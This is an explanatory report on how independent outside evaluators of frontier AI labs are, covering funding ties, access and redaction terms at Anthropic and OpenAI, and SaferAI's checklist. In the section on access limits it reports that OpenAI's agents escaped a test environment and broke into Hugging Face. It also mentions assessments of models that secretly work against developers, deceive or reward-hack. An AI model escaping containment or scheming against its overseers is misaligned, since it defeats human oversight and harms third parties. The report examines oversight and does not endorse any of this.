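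METR has tightened its rules on donations. Barnes was once open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company. But it accepts what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

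Other evaluators accept some money from AI developers. Epoch AI's *Support us* explains that most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but that it also receives funding from, and has contracts with, large AI companies such as Google. Epoch built a leading mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI. It is open about these ties, and a benchmark with checkable answers leaves less room for bias than a risk review does. A sceptical reader might still want to know which models did well on a test that one developer helped create.

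Commercial evaluators usually sell other products or services too. A consulting firm such as Accenture could audit a developer while hoping to win other work from it, and a training data supplier could grade a model trained on its own data. After financial scandals, the United States restricted the other services that auditors and rating agencies can sell to the companies they assess. Applying a similar rule to AI evaluators would be fairly easy, because it only requires checking contracts.

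### Whether METR is independent of Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He named METR as an example and cited the supervisors that regulators place inside banks as a precedent. A few days later, the blogger SE Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not.

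Gyges considers social ties the most serious problem. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that many METR staff would have to step aside under the rules for financial auditors. A bank supervisor works for the government and can send people to prison, whereas METR's staff would be visiting companies where their friends work.

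The rest of Gyges's argument concerns size, money and power. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges points out that tokens are the main thing AI companies sell, so refusing cash while taking free tokens worth millions is not financial independence. A long chain of funding also connects the two organisations. The main funders of Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker funded the organisation from which METR split off and a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the RAND money to end up at METR, but admits this can't be proved. Anthropic can also end the arrangement at any time.

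METR can answer some of this criticism reasonably well. It has repeatedly published reviews that Anthropic can't have welcomed, including its review of the February risk report and, after Gyges wrote, its October review of the case on misalignment. METR has promised to disclose in its reports any conflict it can't remove, and Gyges's best evidence on social ties comes from one of these disclosures. Anthropic has also given up the right to block METR's publications, as UA.News reported in *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but an evaluator whose access Anthropic ended would soon have nothing left to publish.

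In its defence, METR also used to disclaim the role that Gyges says it can't fill. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it explained that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots or research under confidentiality agreements, and that nobody should regard those models as audited. This disclaimer supports METR's reputation for candour more than it supports Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, and Gyges blames METR for not correcting Amodei.

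The funding chain looks like the weakest part of the case. Protos relayed a more dramatic version from the writer Kevin Bass without checking it. That version centres on an Anthropic stake that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved into a nonprofit. Forbes put the donated holding at up to 0.8% of the company, which would be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May valuation. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring no personal benefit. This money would bias a review only if METR softened its findings to raise Anthropic's value, so that a foundation would grow richer and perhaps pass some of the gain along through one or two other organisations. That is a weaker incentive than the ones people usually respond to.

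The social ties and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement are harder to dismiss. METR's critical reviews show that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic by criticizing the company's reasoning. But its two most recent reviews agreed with Anthropic that the current risk was low, and none of its findings has forced Anthropic to call off a major release. No one knows how METR would behave if one did. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This is a good idea, and METR could easily afford it.

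Like Gyges, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, written from inside the campaign group ControlAI, disputes that evaluation organisations are independent of AI companies. It adds that their work moves the burden of proof away from those companies. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* found that METR's people include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies have trained so many of the people who understand frontier models that an evaluator with none of their former employees might be very independent but not very useful.

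Trump administration officials had almost the opposite worry. Eastland reported in Bloomberg's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that they distrusted many safety evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI down. An evaluator who wants to slow AI down would probably be harsh on every developer, whereas one with friends at a single company would favour that company. METR could have both biases, and they wouldn't cancel out.

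### Comparing the remedies

No single rule deals with every tie.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund that developers pay into | A developer no longer pays its own evaluator | Developers can stop paying, and may all prefer lenient evaluators |
| Levy, a charge that the law imposes on developers | Developers can't withhold the money | Someone still has to choose the evaluators, and that body may have its own bias |
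| Random assignment | Shopping for leniency and most of the pull of repeat business | Friendships, and a shortage of qualified evaluators |
| Cooling-off periods | Hopes of a job and loyalty to recent colleagues | Older friendships, and a smaller pool of experts |
| Accreditation | Incompetent or plainly dishonest evaluators | The developer still chooses and pays |
| Random re-checks | False or careless results | Judgements that a second team can't repeat |

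Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund of this kind. Frontier AI companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would convene its founding members to provide the initial money. The rationale is that philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to support the evaluators the field needs. METR's recent fundraising suggests that the best-known evaluators are adequately funded, but smaller ones may be unable to operate without fees from developers.

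The Forum belongs to the developers. If it also controlled who got the grants, evaluators would have to please the developers as a group instead of individually. Scores might become fairer between companies but still be too generous to all of them. The fund would need trustees whom the developers can't appoint or remove, and the developers would need to commit to contributions for several years. A levy would secure those contributions by law, which makes it the more durable choice if a legislature can be persuaded to pass one.

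Accreditation has influential supporters. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes current AI assurance (checking AI systems and vouching for them) as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for making it a profession. Recognised qualifications would help buyers tell serious evaluators from bad ones. But Gujarat certified its pollution auditors and capped how long they could stay with one plant, and they still falsely reported nearly 30% of readings as within the limit. Accreditation is useful mainly once someone has settled who chooses and pays the evaluator.

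For routine tests, the best arrangement would probably resemble Gujarat's, with money from a levy or a well-protected fund, an outside body that assigns evaluators, and re-checks of a random sample. Few people can do deep reviews inside a company, and they need months to learn how it works, so a guaranteed term that the developer can't end early, with funding from outside the company, would suit them better than assignment by lottery. A guaranteed term wouldn't prevent the friendships that are likely to form when evaluators share an office with the people they evaluate. Rotating evaluators helps with that, but some of what they have learned is lost when they leave.

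### What the White House accord means by "independent"

The biggest recent commitment to outside scoring settles none of these questions. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes as one page of text and one page of signatures. The companies agreed to have internal controls on their frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports.

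The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's clause calling for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to judge whether each company's safeguards are working "as intended". The clause applies the word "independent" to both the auditor and its assessments but never defines it. It sets no limit on fees, shares, friendships or past employment, and it lets the company choose the auditor. METR's rule against company money and the accountants' standard that Gyges would apply are both much stricter. The auditor's task is also narrow, since a company with weak controls could pass if they work as designed.

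The accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that he planned to name about ten people to oversee it. That committee could still write a proper definition, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law.

According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies have since agreed that each will "hire an external auditor" by December 31, 2026, and aim to have its board committee meet by the end of January. If "hire" has its usual meaning, the companies will choose and pay their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old system. METR doesn't take money from the companies, so it would have to audit them for free.

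## What the evaluator may see and publish

An evaluator with no ties to a developer still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, read internal records or interview staff. In return, developers usually want some say over what the evaluator publishes. Limits on access and publication can both bias a score, mostly in the developer's favour, even if everyone acts honestly.

### How the limits bias an honest score

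Testing time matters because a test only shows the abilities that testers manage to draw out of a model. More elicitation (better prompts and tools, a bigger computing budget, more effort) can reveal more of a model's abilities but can't reveal ones it doesn't have, so a rushed test tends to make a dangerous model look weaker than it is. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 compared with earlier models, and expected that more elicitation would have produced higher scores.

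Unequal testing times can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a model called Alder can do 70% of the tasks on a hacking test and another called Birch can do 66%, and that testers bring out three-quarters of a model's ability in one week and nine-tenths in eight. If Alder's developer allows one week and Birch's allows eight, Alder scores 0.75 × 70% = 52.5% and Birch scores 0.9 × 66% = 59.4%. Birch looks more dangerous only because its developer allowed more testing time.

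Evidence that an evaluator never sees can reverse the evaluator's conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone with access only to Anthropic's public models could argue that the company's progress hadn't sped up, apart from one jump with Claude Mythos. Scores from its unreleased models rule that out, but an honest evaluator without those scores could easily have reported no lasting acceleration.

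Sometimes an evaluator gets the evidence but doesn't have time to review it all. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later extended this to six. The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If a team can read only a random tenth of a set of records that contains five serious incidents, the chance of missing all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

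A developer that sets an evaluation's scope decides which questions get answered. An evaluator may accurately report that it found nothing alarming in one training run, and readers may take this as good news about the whole company.

The need for permission also distorts the public record. Suppose an evaluator writes ten accurate reports, five favourable and five describing a serious problem. The developers approve all five favourable reports but only two of the others. The public then sees seven reports, of which 71% are favourable instead of 50%. If the evaluator can at least announce that a developer blocked a report, readers can take the three missing reports into account.

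Developers have often had this kind of control. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR and Redwood accepted tighter terms when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

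Evidence can also stay private without any redaction, so a reader may learn very little from counting redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February risk report, lists no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

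### What each level of access can support

In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) should see or how they should report it. Still, the arrangements that evaluators have used or proposed fall into roughly four levels.

| Access | What the evaluator can conclude | What it can't rule out |
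|---|---|---|
| The public product ("black-box" testing) | How the product behaves with its safeguards on | Greater abilities without the safeguards, or problems in unreleased models |
| The model with safeguards relaxed, plus its written reasoning | Roughly what the model can do, and some of its reasons for acting | Good behaviour that appears only in tests |
| Saved versions from training, training data and monitoring records | Where a behaviour came from, and whether the developer's own tests missed it | Problems outside the training runs and records it received |
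| Employee-like access to code, documents and staff | Whether the company's case for safety matches its own records | Problems that nobody has noticed or written down |

A problem found at any of these levels of access is real. For example, the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and deeper access would not have made that finding more valid. Access matters most when an evaluator reports finding no problems.

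METR wants the most extensive access for its own work. In an October proposal quoted by Mother Jones, it said outsiders who study unreleased models should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the code for training models. METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and disclosure of access limits and redactions.

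### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But as of October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' sources, as relayed by The Indian Express. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company staff watch evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that "significant control" didn't accurately describe all its discussions.

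Anthropic's talks had become easier by October 8, and a week later it published its terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators may dispute them publicly. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and also gets employee-like access.

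Six METR staff now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The six can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic is withholding the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share details when they really matter. The six work apart from the rest of METR, and even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects can't see their material. This separation protects Anthropic's secrets but presumably makes it harder for the six to get a second opinion.

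Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms are good by the standards of the field, but how good depends on the categories. Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and an evaluator may need that information to judge how fast a risk is growing.

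In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right that they will miss things, but a lab would find it harder to prepare for six people who can choose where to look than for a larger team with a fixed list of documents.

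Anthropic says that in the lowest tier it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. That is understandable for an inexperienced team, but readers of a favourable first report can't know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavourable one.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and agreed on a separate scope with each:

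- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) METR sets its own priorities within that run.
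- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task) as examples of what those tests should catch.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

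Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms at length, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work. That seems right. The work may be very useful, but a team whose main job is to help OpenAI improve its models is closer to a supplier than an evaluator.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the summer's monitoring exercise, when the evaluators couldn't independently reveal that a redaction existed. Transluce has a stricter limit and can't publish results about internal-only models.

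Apollo's terms also include an unusual rule that it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a safety test, Apollo can look for the records or ask OpenAI to confirm the claim. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can publish the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's claim unless it can establish it independently.

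The rule keeps gossip and misunderstandings out of the report. But OpenAI also learns from a request for confirmation what somebody has been saying, and when only a few people are allowed to talk to Apollo, OpenAI may find it easy to guess who said it.

| Term | Anthropic (METR's tier) | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | A separate agreed question for each assessor |
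| Access | Roughly what internal risk assessors have, minus customer data, legal material and architecture | Models, data, records and staff that each scope calls for |
| Talking to staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Apollo talks to approved staff and must involve OpenAI if others approach it |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
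| What readers learn about redactions | METR can say whether they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Critics compared the November announcement with that pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx thinks interviews are important because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed.

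Mowshowitz agrees that the access is nothing like an employee's, and adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company approves the members of many of the research teams and makes the final decision on much of what they investigate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

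In reply, OpenAI said no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, described the access as deep and said it covered some of OpenAI's most sensitive tools and models.

Ahmad may well be right about the depth of access, since outsiders rarely see saved versions of a model from the middle of training. But an employee can read the company's messages and talk to colleagues without permission. On any ordinary reading, OpenAI hasn't yet done what Altman promised. It calls this a first phase and plans a longer Transluce project with broader access in early 2027, so it could still keep that promise. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on a scope.

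### The three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI said it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him the reason only verbally and without details. In his statement in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

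Balesni gave a similar account. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him as saying OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and said their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

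OpenAI maintains that it fired the three safety researchers for a breach of trust. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. OpenAI agreed with the letter's recommendations and repeated its commitment to outside evaluators.

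Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't publicly described the breach and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Either way, OpenAI's remaining staff may become more cautious. They have seen three colleagues lose their jobs after working closely with outside groups, without learning exactly what was prohibited. They might reasonably tell Apollo as little as possible, and Apollo would have no way to measure how much they were withholding.

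After OpenAI announced the November programme, all three criticised it as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company, outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why those talks were necessary when Altman had already made a public commitment.

### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed example of what deep access can produce. METR set out to measure how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The work began before the embedded programme and is separate from it.

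*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from the news site Bot Mutiny, describes the assessment. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They held around fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw results for unreleased models, including three that had finished training since July.

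For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 with how fast they grew before. A ratio of 2 would mean that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's test scores, relative to the earlier rate | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
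| The same measurement under other analysis choices | – | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same measurement with other developers' models included | 1.4 | – |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | about 2 | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analysing the scores, not the choice of analysis or whether the tests capture the abilities that matter. The range for METR's overall judgement is wider because it allows for both. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, which would make the later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to tests than other companies' models. METR attributes the "about two" judgement to most of the staff who worked on the project and says that disagreement among the staff continues.

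METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI, or roughly 0.8 of a year if Anthropic is gaining one extra year of progress per year. Employees who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Progress had only about doubled, so either they were exaggerating or something else was holding the research back. METR found these reports hard to interpret and was right not to rely on them alone.

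Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but says Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. The redacted material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (getting better models from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

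The missing information about bottlenecks is probably the most serious loss, because bottlenecks affect whether the acceleration will continue. METR saw no evidence of any that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of them changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its final view, which readers have to take on trust.

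According to METR, Anthropic redacted the confidential details because they could help its competitors go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought the company had made the right call, ETV Bharat reported. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed. The reason is a good one for redacting algorithmic techniques, since a competitor could copy them. It's harder to see why it would apply equally to every forecast, and an outsider can't tell which redactions protect the public and which protect Anthropic's business.

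METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public can't weigh it, compare it with other evidence or reach its own conclusions. It concluded that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for questions this important. Despite the redactions, METR published an awkward result and criticised the public version of Anthropic's August risk report in a companion review. But without the redacted evidence, readers can't judge whether the true speed-up is closer to 1.3 or to 3, which would imply very different amounts of time to prepare.

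The scope also shrank during the work. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have been a useful test of a company that says it puts safety first, but dropping it doesn't by itself show that Anthropic had something to hide. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

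## Writing the checklist

An evaluator that has good access to a company and permission to publish still has to decide what to ask. Evaluators that grade several companies usually write a checklist, a fixed list of items that they score in the same way for each company. This makes the scores easier to compare, but the choice of items can favour some companies before scoring begins.

The nonprofit SaferAI has one of the most detailed checklists in the field. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used it to score 12 companies' safety frameworks, the policies that explain how each company will identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models.

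### Why evaluators ask everyone the same questions

SaferAI's checklist has 65 items in four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

- Risk identification covers which dangers the company looks for and how.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept, and what measurements would show that a model had exceeded it.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and continued testing.
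- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them.

A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each item. Zero means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 10% means it barely does, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher did the initial scoring for the first three groups, and a second did it for governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and consistency between companies. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

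The same person did the initial scoring of all 12 companies on any given item, so that person's strictness shouldn't affect the ranking much. SaferAI also published a quotation, its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can say exactly where. This detail also reveals small changes that a single overall grade could easily miss. Between February and August 2025, for example, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several of its commitments, and SaferAI lowered the scores for the affected items.

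Comparisons between the groups of items are less reliable. If you take the best score any company achieved on each item, the total is 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can borrow governance practices from banking or nuclear power, while some of the methods needed for risk analysis may not exist yet. A different person did the initial scoring for governance, so part of the gap could come from a more lenient assessor, though their explanation seems plausible.

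### Promises instead of practice

SaferAI scored only the companies' frameworks, not their other documents or what they did. This was reasonable, because frameworks are formal commitments and counting everything a company publishes would favour the ones that publish most. But this method rewards good documents more than good practice. Amazon's framework spends nearly three pages on security measures and names specific encryption standards, and it scored highest in that category, with 74%. Google DeepMind scored 25%, but the gap probably overstates how much easier Google is to hack than Amazon.

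A company can also score well for a promise it doesn't keep. xAI got 75% on the item about telling the public about its risks. It had released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), despite committing in its framework to share such results. Stelling and colleagues give this example, and also acknowledge that their scores may be too low for companies with strong practices but sparse documentation.

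Another limit they acknowledge is that the items check whether a process exists, not its quality. A company can earn credit for defining a danger threshold even if it sets the threshold far too high, or for promising an outside audit even if it then hires an auditor with little expertise or independence. The plants in Gujarat would have scored well on the audit item even though they hired lenient pollution auditors.

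The scoring scale is also somewhat confusing, because several of its levels refer to how complete a company's "implementation" appears, which nobody can see from a policy document. An assessor might reasonably score how complete the text is, or guess at what the company has done.

### Value judgements in the weights

Any checklist that produces a total score needs weights, which are opinions about how much each item matters. SaferAI publishes its weights, but someone who sees only the ranking won't notice how much it depends on them. For example, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind, and a modest change to the weights would reverse their order.

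| | Meta | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23 | 22 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27 | 21 |
| Risk treatment | 20 | 27 |
| Risk governance | 15 | 12 |
| **Total with equal weights** | **21.25** | **20.5** |
| **Total with risk treatment counted twice** | **21.0** | **21.8** |

Google DeepMind's second total is (22 + 21 + 2 × 27 + 12) / 5 = 21.8. It takes the lead once the weight on risk treatment rises from 25% to more than about 32%, with the other groups sharing the rest equally. Someone who cares more about safeguards than about committees could easily choose such a weight. First place depends just as much on the weights, since OpenAI would overtake Anthropic if either risk identification or risk analysis counted twice. Cohere doesn't exceed 12% in any group, so no weights could bring it near the top.

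Other value judgements are harder to find. Multiplying SaferAI's weights together shows that justifying why a framework leaves out some risks is worth 5% of the total, while a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short is worth only 3.25%. Many people would give the halting policy more weight.

Equal weights don't give each group equal influence on the ranking either. The companies' governance scores have a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 7 for risk analysis, so governance does more to separate them. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, benefits most from this. It came third with 24%, but would have come fifth without the governance items.

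### Scores near the floor

About 42% of SaferAI's 780 scores are zero, and 62% are 10% or lower. Every company got zero on the same three items, one of which is whether the company promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing results item by item, partly because this lets outsiders check each item's "discrimination", or how well it separates stronger from weaker performers. The paper is about tests of AI models, but the idea also applies to ratings of companies. An item on which every company scores zero has no discrimination, because it lowers all the totals by the same amount and doesn't help rank the companies. However, SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard to show how far AI companies are from industries such as aviation, and the zeros are informative for that purpose.

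A ranking of low scores depends heavily on fine distinctions, such as whether a framework "barely" or "partially" addresses a subject. Google DeepMind scored 10% on 20 items and Meta did on 11. If an assessor gave all of those items 25% instead, Google DeepMind's total would rise by about 5 points and Meta's by about 3, putting Google DeepMind ahead without any change to the weights.

### Writing for the test

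Companies can read a published checklist and write their documents to match it. A framework that equalled the best existing score on every item would get 54%, three times the median. Stelling and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger commitments are feasible. But because they scored only documents, a company could also get 54% by copying its rivals' best paragraphs without changing its practices.

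There is some evidence that effort on paperwork pays. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 items about what they disclose. Companies that wrote their own reports for the index scored considerably higher than those whose information the researchers had to collect. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the effort companies put in strongly affects their scores. Lambert (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, had complained that the first edition was mostly a "pay-to-win game", which a company could win by hiring people to write something about every item. (One of Lambert's three co-authors was SE Gyges, who later wrote the critique of METR.)

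So far, though, most companies don't seem to be trying very hard to get the top score. The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Harder questions may explain part of that fall, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) says the new edition set a higher standard for disclosures. But the five Frontier Model Forum members it scored all ranked in the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid the bottom without caring much about the top.

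That could change if insurers or regulators start relying on the scores. But California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less, which may lower their scores because SaferAI's checklist gives vague promises lower marks.

G42 had an unusual advantage because SaferAI helped write its framework. SaferAI then ranked G42 above Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, using a checklist it had derived from an earlier paper on risk management that three of the study's authors had helped write. People who know what SaferAI considers a good framework would naturally help G42 write one that scores well by SaferAI's standards, even if nobody scored it generously. Stelling and colleagues were right to disclose SaferAI's help in a footnote, but it would have been better to have outsiders score G42 or to leave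 it out of the ranking.

### Questions that mean different things for different developers

Lambert also objected that the transparency index took points from BLOOM-Z, a research model that anyone can download, for not disclosing how many people it affected or which industries used it. A company that runs a chatbot can answer those questions, but people who release a model for download usually can't see who uses it. Lambert and the co-authors counted more than ten questions that didn't apply to BLOOM-Z. They disclosed that they had worked on the model or belonged to institutions involved in it, so they weren't neutral. But Tech Policy Press' *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also found that open developers, who have less control over how people deploy their models, disclosed less about the effects.

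Researchers who design exams call this fault differential item functioning. An item has it when members of two groups who are equally good at what the test measures have different chances of passing that item. A difference in the groups' average scores isn't enough to show this fault. Open developers tend to score higher on the transparency index overall, but an item can still be unfair to them.

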